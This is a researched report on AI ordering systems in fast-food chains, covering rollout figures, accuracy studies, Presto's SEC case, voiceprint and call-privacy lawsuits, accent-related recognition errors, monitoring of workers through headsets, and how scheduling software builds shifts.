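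Mathews' published remarks were about where and when Taco Bell should use voice ordering. The BBC reported that Mathews would consider leaving the software out of drive-throughs in some cases. Restaurant Business' *Restaurant AI gets a much-needed reality check* (2025) concluded that the chain was taking a closer look, not pulling out. Headlines at the time, however, reported that the rollout had stalled or paused, and Restaurant Dive wrote in 2026 that Yum "had to slow down and rethink deployment".

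The restaurant counts suggest that any pause was short. Taco Bell went from just over 100 restaurants in July 2024 to just over 500 in August 2025, an average of about 31 a month, and then to 890 by July 2026, about 35 a month. The figures are rounded, and the company could have stopped for a while and caught up later. Its rethink in 2025 was about how restaurants should use the software.

Taco Bell does not seem to have changed supplier, although accounts of its suppliers conflict. Axios' *Nvidia and Yum Brands team up to expand AI ordering* (2025) reported that Yum announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia in March 2025 and planned to put AI tools into about 500 restaurants across its four brands. Restaurant Dive later described the 500 restaurants of that summer as running the Nvidia-based system. However, the BBC counted 500 Taco Bells added since 2023, when the Omilia partnership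 began, and the AI Incident Database names Omilia's software in the water order. The two figures of 500 may have been confused. If so, Taco Bell expanded with the supplier whose software had embarrassed it, whereas McDonald's left its supplier.

In July 2026, Omilia announced an agreement to continue Taco Bell's rollout, which was then at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states. The company says its software adjusts to each restaurant's menu and current stock, which would help prevent it from selling items that have run out. It also reports that restaurants with the software keep their staff longer. That may be true, but they might have done so anyway if Taco Bell or its franchisees put the system into well-run restaurants first.

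In *How KFC and Taco Bell's top technologist is embracing AI and automation* (Kell, 2026), Jim Dausch, Yum's chief digital and technology officer, called the project a "learning journey". The only change he described was making the handover between software and workers smoother. He also said franchisees resist any tool that cannot pay for itself through higher sales or less waste. Yum hopes voice ordering will increase the size of orders, which gives the company and its franchisees a reason to tolerate some mistakes.

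Taco Bell's software made errors that a person would not, but the company decided that it was worth keeping with staff close by. Neither Omilia's press release nor Dausch's interview covers whether restaurants still go back to human order takers when they are busy. The 890 restaurants may therefore be using the software all day or only between rushes, which would be a much smaller achievement.

### Wendy's

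Wendy's spent longer on testing. In May 2023, the company and Google Cloud announced a pilot of FreshAI, an order taker built on Google's large language models (Google Cloud, 2023), and the first site opened in Columbus, Ohio, the following month. Matt Spessard, Wendy's chief information officer, described the work in *Inside Wendy's drive-thru AI that makes ordering fast food even faster* (Kell, 2024). Before opening, the team mapped customers' language onto the menu in a laboratory so that, for instance, a request for a milkshake would produce a Frosty, the chain's frozen dessert. After opening, Wendy's staff spent thousands of hours in the dining room talking to crew and customers, and they adjusted the voice to make it friendlier.

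Wendy's system was in four restaurants by December 2023, according to Chain Store Age, and in 36 by October 2024, all in Ohio and Florida. By then it could also take orders in Spanish. Asked about McDonald's withdrawal, Spessard said Wendy's was increasingly confident in its own approach and in Google as a partner.

Wendy's had financial reasons to be confident in voice ordering. Its then chief executive, Kirk Tanner, told analysts that the software increased the average bill. He also said it had improved labour efficiency enough to add 0.8 percentage points to the profit margin of company-run restaurants, Restaurant Business reported. For a restaurant at the industry's median margin of 4.0%, that would raise profit by a fifth. Tanner was speaking to investors, though, and those margins also depend on much else, including menu prices.

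Wendy's owned and ran all 36 of those restaurants, so it kept the labour savings itself. To expand further, it had to persuade franchisees, who would weigh the system's cost against their own profits. Wendy's said in its project update, *Transforming the Ordering Experience*, that FreshAI had expanded nationwide and would go into more company-run and franchised restaurants during 2025. The recipe website Drizzle Me Skinny says about 100 restaurants were using the system at the time and the target was 500 to 600 by the end of the year. That is a weak source for a company's plans, but McGraw Hill also mentions hundreds more locations.

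It is unclear whether Wendy's reached that target. Durbin (2026) reported in *Wendy's closes hundreds of restaurants after plunge in same-store sales* that in February 2026 the chain was closing several hundred American restaurants after sales at existing ones fell steeply. In July, Hong (2026) still listed FreshAI among the systems in use in *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems*. Hong also quoted the finance chief, Ken Cook, on digital plans, but these concerned the app and ways to pay. Wendy's did not immediately respond to Hong's request for comment. In October, Betz (2026) wrote in *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering* that Wendy's was expanding the technology, but gave no number.

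Wendy's does not appear to have withdrawn the system or changed supplier, since Google has been its partner throughout. If the rollout did fall short, money is a plausible reason, because owners whose sales are falling have less to spend on new systems. Accuracy is another, since mystery shoppers in 2025 found staff stepping in on about a third of automated orders at Wendy's. The company has not publicly said which mattered more.

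### Chick-fil-A keeps its order takers

Andrew Cathy, the chief executive of Chick-fil-A, said in October 2026 that the chain would not use AI to replace its drive-through order takers. He told CNBC that hospitality was too important to creating a warm environment for customers, and said, "We're not gonna substitute that interaction with technology." But the company, which calls its approach "human plus," is exploring uses for AI behind the scenes.

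The decision was a commercial judgement about what Chick-fil-A sells and was not prompted by a failure. Its customers have the longest visits in the Intouch study but are still nearly always satisfied. Alex Susskind, who studies restaurant operations at Cornell University, told Sataua that the chain's staff make the wait more tolerable. They often stand outside with tablets, taking orders and directing cars through queues that can circle the building.

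Those tablets also reduce how much the software could help. Workers walking along the queue can take several orders at once, so one slow order does not hold up everyone behind it. Chick-fil-A would save wages by replacing these workers, but it would probably not save much time and would lose the part of the visit that its customers seem to like.

McDonald's also talks about hospitality but reaches the opposite conclusion. It sees order taking as a chore that keeps workers away from customers, while Cathy sees it as the moment when the worker and the customer meet. Who is right may depend on the restaurant. A worker standing beside the car with time to talk offers more warmth than a harassed one taking orders through a crackling speaker while packing bags.

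Surveys give some support to both. Hong reports that the research firm Metrigy found about 80% of consumers would rather speak to a human order taker than to AI, and that businesses greatly overestimate how many prefer AI. Yet 97% of the mystery shoppers who used automated drive-throughs for Intouch were satisfied, according to WIRED. Both results can hold because a customer who would have preferred a person may still be content with a quick and correct order. The share of people in Metrigy's surveys who preferred AI rose by more than four percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026, but was still only about 22%.

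## Accuracy figures and the people behind the automated voice

Wendy's has said that its automated order taker handled 86% of orders without help from staff. PYMNTS cites a 2026 drive-through report by the trade magazine QSR, which puts the equivalent figure at 40% for orders that mystery shoppers placed at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. Both figures can be accurate, because they depend on who was counting, which orders they included and what they regarded as help. The definition of help mattered most at Presto, a supplier that reported rates above 95% while workers overseas typed in the orders.

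### What the companies report

| Company | Figure | What it measures | Who counted, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendy's | 86% | Orders finished without restaurant staff | Wendy's, in its first few restaurants |
| Wendy's | 22 seconds faster | Service time against the regional average | Wendy's, in its first test in Columbus |
| McDonald's | Above 90% | Accuracy (of orders or of items is unclear) | McDonald's, in a five-restaurant test |
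| Checkers and Rally's | Halved since January 2026 | Orders needing staff intervention | The chain, on 1.1 million orders a month |
| Bojangles | 98% | "Success rate" | The chain and its supplier, Hi Auto, on 1 million orders a week |

The Wendy's completion figure dates from the months after its first site opened in 2023. Roth's *Chatbots at the drive-thru are just the beginning* describes it as the share of orders the software got right without an employee, which combines completion and accuracy. If the software finished 86% of orders alone and 90% of those were correct, it got only 77% of all orders right without help. The 22-second figure, which Kell reported, comes from the initial test in Columbus. Wendy's had people in that dining room for thousands of hours, and that much attention may make a restaurant faster than its neighbours regardless of who takes the orders.

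PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Fired Its AI. Now It’s Back With Google’s* (2026) reports that ArchIQ had processed 1 million transactions at the five test restaurants by June, but McDonald's 90% figure may not apply to all of them. At 270 drive-through orders a day each, the restaurants would need two years to reach that total. A typical McDonald's with $3.8 million in sales and a $10 average order handles about 1,000 orders a day in all, and five of those would reach a million in a little over six months. So the million probably includes orders that nobody spoke to the software.

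Checkers and Rally's has committed itself for longer than most. It has extended its contract with Hi Auto to 2030, according to Hi Auto (2026), and plans to have the software in more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. The value of halving staff interventions depends on how common they were to begin with. At 1.1 million orders a month, going from 20% to 10% spares the crew 110,000 interventions a month, while going from 2% to 1% spares them 11,000. The chain's own early publicity would imply the smaller number, if the pilot results it reported had held up. Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Checkers and Rally's To Put AI Tech in the Drive-Thru* relays the chain's claim that more than 98% of orders in a four-month pilot needed minimal help.

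QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026) gives a 98% success rate for Bojangles, a chicken chain that also uses Hi Auto. Hi Auto reports 93% unassisted completion for its system generally. Either Bojangles does much better than Hi Auto's other customers or "success" is a looser test than unassisted completion. Even at 98%, about 20,000 of every million weekly orders fail that test.

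### What the mystery shoppers found

Intouch Insight has sent shoppers to automated drive-throughs two summers in a row, with 40 visits at each of three chains. In its *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), the software took the entire order 72% of the time, handed over to an employee 21% of the time, and only greeted the customer the other 7%. Orders were accurate 81% of the time when the software worked alone and 95% of the time when an employee took over.

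That second figure rests on about 25 orders, so one more mistake would have moved it by four points. The employees were also getting the harder orders, since they stepped in mostly when the software couldn't handle a change to an item, answer a question or deal with something that had sold out. Changes and special requests accounted for 62% of the software's wrong orders too.

The shoppers went back in June and July 2026, this time to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants reported to be using the software. The software took part in the order on 92 of 120 visits and finished 77 of those orders by itself. Some restaurants may switch it off when they are busy, as Taco Bell's technology chief had suggested they might, or the list of locations may have been out of date.

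| Intouch shoppers at automated drive-throughs | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders the software began that it also finished | 77% | 84% |
| Order accuracy | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Order accuracy, all 13 chains in the main study | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| Customer had to repeat part of the order | 34% | Nearly 30% |
| Customer was offered an extra or an upgrade | 71% | 79.2% |
| Satisfied with the visit | 97% | 94.2% |

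Accuracy at these sites rose from well below the industry average to slightly above it. The improvement is probably real, though chance alone would produce an increase from 99 correct orders to 109 about 6% of the time.

The 90.8% also seems to include the 28 visits on which the software took no part of the order. It corresponds to 109 correct orders out of 120, and no whole number out of the other 92 visits gives that percentage. If the staff made no mistakes on the 28, the software's orders were 88% accurate. If the staff made mistakes at the usual rate, the software's orders were about 91% accurate. Both figures are close to a person's score, which was not the case a year earlier.

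In one of the remaining errors, a customer wanted chilli instead of fries with a combo meal, and the software kept the fries, added the chilli and charged for both.

### Reconciling 86% and 40%

The software finished 77 orders, which is 84% of those it began and 64% of all visits. A company using its own logs would naturally calculate the first figure, because the logs would have no record of orders the software never started. The 84% is well within sampling error of the 86% Wendy's reported.

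That leaves QSR's 40% as the only figure that doesn't match the others. It covers the same three chains in the same year, yet it is less than half of what Intouch's counts imply. It is also supposed to be double the previous year's rate, whereas Intouch's figure rose by only seven points. If both describe the same visits, QSR must be applying a stricter test, perhaps leaving out any order that the customer had to repeat. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) lists "Automation vs. true AI ordering" among its topics, so Intouch did draw some further distinction. I would put more weight on the Intouch counts because they are reported with the number of orders.

 

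Test orders are also harder than everyday ones. For an earlier round in January 2025, Intouch Insight (2025) told shoppers to order a main item, a side and a drink and to request a change. Suppose the software completes 95% of plain orders but only 40% of those with a special request. Shoppers who always make a request would record a 40% completion rate, while a restaurant where one customer in six makes one would record 86% with the same software.

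Shoppers can also miss human help that a company would know about. They notice when a human voice comes on the speaker, but not when a worker with a headset corrects the order on the till or someone in another country enters it.

### Presto's remote workers

Presto Automation, a California company, made most of its money from tablets that let diners pay at the table. In 2021 it was preparing to go public by merging with a listed shell company. It wanted investors to see it as an AI business, but it had no voice software of its own ready to sell. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened next.

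Presto licensed Hi Auto's software and sold it under the name Presto Voice. From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in a restaurant ran on Hi Auto's technology, while Presto's announcements referred to "our technology". Presto completed a merger in September 2022 and received about $49.8 million from the accompanying share sale.

That same month Presto began installing software it had built itself. The program turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who typed the order into the restaurant's system. The program then read back a confirmation in a synthetic voice. It could not process an order without the workers. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors in five filings that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking.

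Presto also advertised "non-intervention" rates above 95%. These rates counted interventions by the restaurant's own staff but not by the remote workers. In January 2023 a Presto executive objected that the company was quoting them to investors when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". An analyst who covered the shares had understood the rates to mean that no human was involved.

A more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, could finish some orders by itself, but people entered about 70% of orders. Presto disclosed all this in stages between October and December 2023, after learning that the regulator was investigating. It also admitted that its average non-intervention rate was 85%.

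That 85% is useful for judging other companies' claims because at most of those restaurants a person entered every order, and restaurant staff still had to step in on about one in seven. The remote workers had only a transcript, so they may have been unable to correct the speech recogniser when it misheard. Wendy's reported almost the same rate, 86%, for software that matched the words to the menu on its own, which looks fairly respectable by comparison.

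On 14 January 2025, the SEC issued an order finding that Presto had made materially misleading statements to investors and had no proper process for checking its filings. The provision on misleading statements requires only negligence, not intent. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC ordered it not to break the same rules again. The SEC imposed no fine after considering the company's finances. Nasdaq had suspended trading in the shares the previous August.

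The remote workers who typed most orders were probably working for chains other than Checkers, although accounts of this case often mention Checkers and Roth lists it among Presto's customers, alongside Carl's Jr., Hardee's and Dairy Queen. The SEC's findings of 100% and then 70% human entry apply to Presto's own software, but Presto's largest customer, called Customer A in the SEC's order, used Hi Auto's. Checkers is very likely Customer A, because it told Restaurant Dive that Presto had been reselling Hi Auto's system to it. Presto's executives understood that Hi Auto used human agents "to some extent", but the SEC's order doesn't give the share of entries those agents handled.

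There is nothing wrong with remote order taking in itself. One person can cover several quiet restaurants, and the crew doesn't have to take orders over a headset, whether a program or a person abroad does it instead. But whoever is paying cares which one it is, because a remote workforce has to grow with the number of orders, while a program can handle more at little extra cost.

### Speed, bigger bills and staffing

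Companies promote automated ordering as faster, but the evidence for this has weakened. Intouch Insight found in 2024 that visits with automated ordering were 29 seconds faster than average. In 2025 service time, from ordering to leaving, was 3 minutes 53 seconds at automated sites against 4 minutes 15 seconds across the study. But that average included slow chains such as Chick-fil-A. Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's averaged 3 minutes 57 seconds that year, so if the shoppers visited those three chains in 2025 as well, the advantage was about four seconds. In the 2026 study, total time was 5 minutes 14 seconds at automated sites and 5 minutes 15 seconds at the same chains overall.

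Misunderstandings may be using up the time that automation saves. In 2025, customers who did not have to repeat their order finished 85 seconds sooner. At automated sites, 34% had to repeat something, compared with 22% overall. If the repeating itself caused the delay, cutting the 34% to 22% would save about ten seconds a car. But some of the delay surely reflects long, complicated orders that would have been slow anyway.

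The case for upselling is stronger. In 2026 software offered an extra on 79.2% of visits, 20 percentage points more than the same chains overall. Arc, a start-up that sells drive-through ordering software, says restaurants see the average bill rise by 4% to 5%, according to Fortune (2026). That is a large increase to get from asking more often. On 100 orders of $10 each, a 4% rise is $40, which would have to come from 20 extra offers. If a quarter of customers accept, each must spend another $8, nearly the price of a second meal. The increase is more plausible at a chain whose staff rarely ask. Taco Bell's staff offered an extra on only 37% of visits in 2025, so software would make 42 more offers per 100 orders, and at the same acceptance rate each customer who accepts would need to spend about $4 more.

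Taco Bell's supplier has been more modest, reporting sales "on par or better" at restaurants with the software. Yum's chief legal officer, Erika Burkhardt, agrees with the supplier that the software helps to keep staff, and says it does so by making the job easier. PYMNTS cites official figures showing that 3.5% of workers in hotels and food service quit in August 2026, the highest rate of any American industry. At that rate, a restaurant with 30 staff would have to replace about one a month.

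Only 6% of restaurants use AI to take customers' orders, according to a National Restaurant Association survey that Restaurant Dive reported in 2026, though many of the rest have no drive-through.

### What customers prefer

In a January 2025 YouGov poll on who should take drive-through orders, 55% of Americans preferred a person, 4% preferred an AI chatbot and 21% had no preference, Roth reports. Metrigy's surveys put support for AI at about 22%. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Metrigy's shares for people and AI add up to roughly 100%, leaving no room for those with no preference, who outnumbered those preferring the chatbot by about five to one in YouGov's poll. Hong reports that businesses told Metrigy they thought about 40% of customers preferred AI, which is higher than either survey found.

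People who have tried automated ordering view it more favorably. In a survey by Intouch Insight (2024), 19% of consumers had used a voice system at a drive-through, and 61% of those called the experience positive. Among the 2026 mystery shoppers, 63% found the software easy to deal with and 21.7% found it difficult. Their satisfaction with the whole visit was higher, at 94.2%, but that figure also covers the food and the staff at the window. Intouch pays its shoppers, and ordinary customers may be less patient. Automated sites led others in satisfaction by six points in 2025, which Intouch attributed partly to novelty, but by less than half a point in 2026.

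Some customers try to bypass the software before finding out whether it can take their order. Roth describes people recommending that customers place an absurd order or switch to another language to reach a human. Each of those orders counts as a staff intervention, even if the software could have handled what the customer wanted.

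## Voice recordings, accents and listening headsets

Customers have sued over how restaurants and their suppliers handle voice recordings. Researchers have found that speech recognition software makes more mistakes with some accents and dialects, and Burger King has tested headsets that listen to its staff. The lawsuits provide the fullest record, though the best-known one ended before any court weighed the evidence. Very little is known about how well these systems work for customers with disabilities.

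### The Illinois voiceprint suit

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a business to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a fingerprint, face scan or voiceprint. The business must also publish a policy for destroying the data. Damages are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, according to *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a guide for employers from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

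Unlike a recording, a voiceprint is a set of measurements of a voice that could identify the speaker. The Act lists the term without defining it, which left room for argument about whether it covers software that measures voices only to work out what customers are ordering.

Shannon Carpenter sued McDonald's in 2021 after ordering from the automated voice at one of its restaurants in Lombard, Illinois. According to the court's opinion, published on FindLaw as *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation*, he alleged that the software extracted the pitch, volume and duration of his speech and inferred his age, gender, accent and nationality. He also alleged that McDonald's combined voiceprints with licence-plate scans to recognise returning customers and suggest items they might like. He based much of this on a patent on the technology of Apprente, the voice company that McDonald's had bought. McDonald's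 replied that the patent described software for understanding orders and had nothing to do with identifying anyone.

In January 2022 Judge Charles Norgle let the main claim go ahead. He agreed with McDonald's that pitch, accent or age alone cannot identify a person. But Carpenter had alleged that McDonald's used its measurements to recognise individuals, and at that stage a judge has to treat factual allegations as true. Norgle called the inference that McDonald's had collected voiceprints reasonable, "though far from proven". He dismissed a second claim, that the company had disclosed the voiceprints, because Carpenter offered no facts to support it.

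Law360's *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation* describes the suit as a $5 million class action. At $1,000 per customer, 5,000 customers would reach that sum. Ten restaurants that each take 270 drive-through orders a day would serve that many in about two days, ignoring repeat visits, so a chain has good reason to take such a suit seriously even if it expects to win.

Later evidence seems to have favoured McDonald's. In April 2023 the company asked the court to decide the case without a trial. In its brief, McDonald's (2023) explained that the software turned speech into a sequence of basic sounds and matched the sequence to menu items. To do this, it calculated numbers that summarise the sound of the voice, which a speaker-identification program can also use. Such a program would also need a model of a known person's voice for comparison and a long enough sample of speech. According to the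 brief, experts for both sides agreed that the McDonald's system did not have all of these, and Carpenter's expert concluded that it "did not perform speaker recognition". McDonald's also said the system did not keep the numbers.

Its argument about consent was weaker. A sign at the drive-through warned of audio and video recording for "service improvement and quality assurance purposes", and Carpenter returned there in December 2021, after suing. But the Act requires a written release, and the sign did not mention voiceprints.

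The court never ruled on any of this. In July 2023 the two sides agreed to dismiss the case. Mealey's *Customer, McDonald's* reports that the dismissal was with prejudice, so Carpenter cannot bring the claim again. Jones Day's *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023) presents the outcome as a success for its client. Nothing made public in the case shows that McDonald's made voiceprints, but the detailed technical account suggesting that it didn't comes from McDonald's own lawyers.

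A chain with a newer system may find the same defence harder to make. In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to throw out a suit against Meta under the Illinois law (Varona, 2026, *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). Meta said it had never used the customer's recordings to identify her. Judge Susan Illston held that the law applies if the company could have done so, and pointed to Meta's ability to link recordings to user accounts. Norgle had taken a similar view of the law in 2022. McDonald's relied partly on its voice logs not containing customers' app account numbers. A restaurant whose order taker asks for a loyalty code and stores it beside the recording would lose part of that argument.

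### Suits over telephone orders

Most of the newer restaurant cases concern software that answers the phone. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, and gave her name, address and card number to an automated voice supplied by another company, ConverseNow. She said she thought only Domino's was on the line. She sued under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which bars outsiders from listening in on a call without the consent of everyone involved.

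ConverseNow argued that it was a tool Domino's used, much like a tape recorder. Judge Illston rejected that argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). ConverseNow's own website and privacy policy described using calls to improve its products, and a supplier that can use a conversation for its own purposes counts as an outsider. The ruling decided only whether the claim could proceed. MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026) reports that the company agreed to settle before the facts were tested at trial.

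A suit filed in July 2026 makes a similar complaint about SoundHound, whose software answers phones for several restaurant chains. The customer alleges that calls go to SoundHound's servers before any human greeting plays. According to *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026), her case is easier to prove because she is relying on a section of the California law that covers mobile and cordless calls whether or not they are confidential. Three Illinois residents have also sued Domino's and ConverseNow over voiceprints (*Domino’s Illegally Captures Illinois Customers’ Voiceprints During Calls, Class Action Says*). Another customer dropped a suit against both companies in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Drops Domino’s Suit Over Use of Phone Calls to Train AI* (2025).

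The California suits may not apply to the drive-through, where there is no phone call and people in the next car can often hear the order. Illston's reasoning about suppliers could still matter, because a supplier that trains its software on drivers' recordings is using them for its own purposes. Such training is also one of the main ways to improve the software's recognition of accents it handles badly.

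### Accents and dialects

In the best-known measurement of unequal errors, from 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on recognising Caribbean speech in emergency calls, also gives these figures. At those rates, a ten-word order would have three or four wrong words instead of two. But a burger order should be easier to recognise than an interview because the software has the menu.

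Some of the errors come from pronunciation. Many speakers of African American English drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "cold" sounds like "coal". *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites research in the Pacific Northwest that found this to be the most common source of dialect-related errors. Software that matches sounds to a menu could probably correct "coal brew" to "cold brew", unless the misheard word is also on the menu.

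The gap has probably changed since 2020, but it is hard to say by how much. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review, finds consistently higher error rates for these speakers, but the studies it cites as evidence are from 2020 to 2022. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) concludes that speech technology still falls short for them. It also cites work showing that Whisper, the recogniser in the coffee-shop test, does better on North American accents than on British or Australian ones.

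More training speech can help a great deal. On Jamaican Patois, *TRIDENT* reports, a large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 89%, while a smaller version trained further on Patois recordings got 30%. The researchers behind that result fitted a formula to their tests:

WER = 158.06 × *M*^(−0.255) × *D*^(−0.269)

Here WER is the word error rate, *M* is the size of the model and *D* is the amount of training speech. Doubling the speech cuts errors by about 17%, and using ten times as much cuts them by 46%. The formula describes one language variety and may not hold for a Texan accent at a burger chain. But a company that records thousands of orders a day has far more speech than the 43 hours in the Patois collection.

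Deleting recordings quickly protects the privacy of customers the software mishears, but keeping them may help it understand those same customers. A chain could avoid much of this conflict by asking volunteers with a range of accents to record sample orders, with their written consent.

No chain or supplier appears to have published order accuracy by accent at a working drive-through. The closest available evidence is an anonymous report that IBM's system struggled with accents at McDonald's. Intouch counted how many shoppers had to repeat themselves, but the total does not show whether some groups had to do so more often than others.

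To detect a difference between 90% accuracy for one group of customers and 85% for another, a chain would need only about 700 orders from each. Sorting customers into groups is awkward, because software that labelled every driver's accent would be doing one of the things Carpenter accused McDonald's of. It would be safer to hire testers, who can describe their own accents.

### Customers who stutter or are deaf

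A person who stutters may be stuck on a word for a second or more, and a half-second silence timer would take that pause as the end of the order. Software that uses the words to predict whether a sentence is finished should do better, but the pause tests by He and colleagues used only fluent speech, so they are only a rough guide to how it handles stuttering.

Deaf customers had trouble with drive-through speakers long before automation, since a worker on a headset is no easier for them to hear than a synthetic voice. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires restaurants to communicate effectively with customers who have hearing or speech disabilities, and to provide aids unless doing so would be an undue burden or fundamentally change the service. The restaurant can usually choose any method that works, and a written note may be enough for a simple food order.

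The main alternatives to the speaker are the chain's app and ordering at the window. Ordering at the window works only if staff expect it, and a customer sent back to the speaker has no usable way to order. A screen with a transcript, like the one in Google's pilot, could make an automated lane easier to use than an ordinary one for someone who is hard of hearing.

Customers usually have to ask aloud for a crew member, which doesn't help if they can't speak or the software can't understand them. A button on the speaker post would work for these customers, and for everyone else when the microphone fails.

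### What the crew hears

Crew members deal with many automated-ordering customers just after something has gone wrong. A worker who takes over a failed order has to fix it and calm the driver, and a worker monitoring the headset also hears what customers shout at the software. Few workers have described this publicly. De Jong and colleagues interviewed staff for Google, which was selling the system. The claims that automated ordering makes the job easier may be right, but they come mostly from Yum and its supplier.

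Workers have said more about software that monitors them. In February 2026 Burger King was testing headsets with a voice assistant called Patty, built with OpenAI's technology, in 500 American restaurants. Durbin (2026) reports in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that Patty can recite recipes, warn a manager that the drinks machine is low on Diet Coke and take sold-out items off digital menus. It can also track when employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers.

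Burger King told Durbin that the tool was for coaching, saying, "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts." But Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* says that Patty scores workers on friendliness. Gizmodo's *Surveillance With a Smile* reports that managers can ask for a friendliness score for a location or a shift, which could reconcile the two accounts because the score is for a group. However, if one person takes all the drive-through orders on a shift, the shift's score is that person's score.

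Counting phrases is also a crude way to measure friendliness. A bored worker who recites all three phrases would score higher than a warm one who says "Hey, good to see you again". HCAMag's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot* says Burger King is also working on capturing tone, which would address that problem but require a much more subjective judgement. If accents led the headset to catch 95% of one worker's polite phrases and 85% of another's, two equally courteous people would get different scores. The phrases are short and common, so the real gap may be small, but Burger King does not appear to have published any test of it.

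There is no public evidence that a Burger King worker has lost shifts or a job because of Patty, but scores from a different system have reportedly led to discipline at a Domino's in Texas. In *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, Waite (2026) interviewed Corrin Kearney, a pizza delivery driver there. An app from Drivosity scores each trip from 0 to 100 on speed, braking, acceleration and cornering. Kearney said managers write up drivers who score below 85 and eventually lock them out of the Domino's system, and that the app penalises drivers who brake hard to avoid a crash. Domino's and Drivosity did not respond to Waite. This is one worker's account of one store, but QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) says scores from such systems can influence scheduling, discipline and job security more widely.

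*Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Alexandra Mateescu, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, as saying that fast-food companies use their workers "as guinea pigs". A researcher named König, who has reviewed studies of workplace monitoring, told Scientific American that monitored workers may briefly do better and then tend to go back to their normal routines. If Burger King's crews do the same, a rise in "thank you" during the pilot would be a poor guide to how they greet customers a year later.

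## How scheduling software builds a week of shifts

Scheduling software affects a fast-food worker's life more than a listening headset does, because it largely determines which hours they work and so what they earn. Because the software looks for the cheapest schedule, it can produce short shifts, on-call shifts and late changes even when the forecast is right.

### From past sales to a headcount

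Kronos' *About Forecasting*, part of the manual for a workforce program now sold under the name UKG, explains how the program works out a headcount. It predicts each day's sales or customer numbers from earlier weeks and years. It then spreads the total over the day in 15-minute blocks, following the pattern of similar days. (Other restaurants plan in half-hours.)

The manual's example forecasts customers for next Monday between 9 and 10 a.m. from the last three Mondays, which had 30, 10 and 74 customers. The plain average is 38, about half the busiest figure and nearly four times the quietest. If a promotion brought in the 74 customers, someone can mark that day as a special event and the program will adjust for it. If headquarters announces next week's promotion too late for anyone to enter it, the forecast will be too low.

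The program then multiplies the forecast by labour standards, the time the company allows for each task, such as four seconds to scan an item. Some work, such as sweeping the floor, doesn't depend on sales. A restaurant that allows three minutes of labour per order needs six workers for 120 orders an hour. If the company cuts the standard to two and a half minutes, the restaurant needs five for the same forecast.

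The calculation often gives a fraction, such as 3.7 workers, and the company chooses the fraction at which the program rounds up. Rounding down 0.4 of a worker for 12 hours a day removes about 34 hours of staffing a week, almost a full-time job.

### Choosing the shifts

The mathematics of choosing shifts is old. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) traces it to two papers from 1954, by Edie and by Dantzig. Dantzig's approach was to list every possible shift and choose a set that covers the need. A small version looks like this:

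minimise Σ *cᵢₛxᵢₛ* + *p* Σ *uₜ*

subject to:

Σ *aₛₜxᵢₛ* + *uₜ* ≥ *nₜ* for every time block *t*

Σ *hₛxᵢₛ* ≤ *Hᵢ* for every worker *i*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Σ | Add up, over all the workers, shifts or blocks concerned |
| *i*, *s*, *t* | A worker; a possible shift, such as Friday from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m.; a 15-minute block |
| *xᵢₛ* | 1 if worker *i* gets shift *s*, otherwise 0 (always 0 if the worker is unavailable) |
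| *cᵢₛ* | The wages for that worker on that shift |
| *aₛₜ* | 1 if shift *s* includes block *t*, otherwise 0 |
| *nₜ* | The number of workers needed in block *t* |
| *uₜ* | The number of workers missing in block *t*, never below 0 |
| *p* | The penalty for one missing worker in one block |
| *hₛ* | The length of shift *s* in hours |
| *Hᵢ* | The most hours worker *i* may work that week |

The program looks for the schedule with the lowest total of wages and understaffing penalties. The first limit makes it either cover each block or incur the penalty, and the second keeps each worker within a weekly maximum. If *p* is $10 and the shortest shift costs $60, the program will leave the schedule one worker short for an hour, when the penalty is $40, but will add a shift if the shortage would last two hours, when the penalty would be $80.

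Scheduling even one restaurant is a large mathematical problem. INFORMS (2004), the professional society for operations research, cites an example with 150 employees, three work areas and 30 shifts that needs about 100,000 variables. Each variable is roughly one yes-or-no choice for a combination of worker, area, shift and day of the week.

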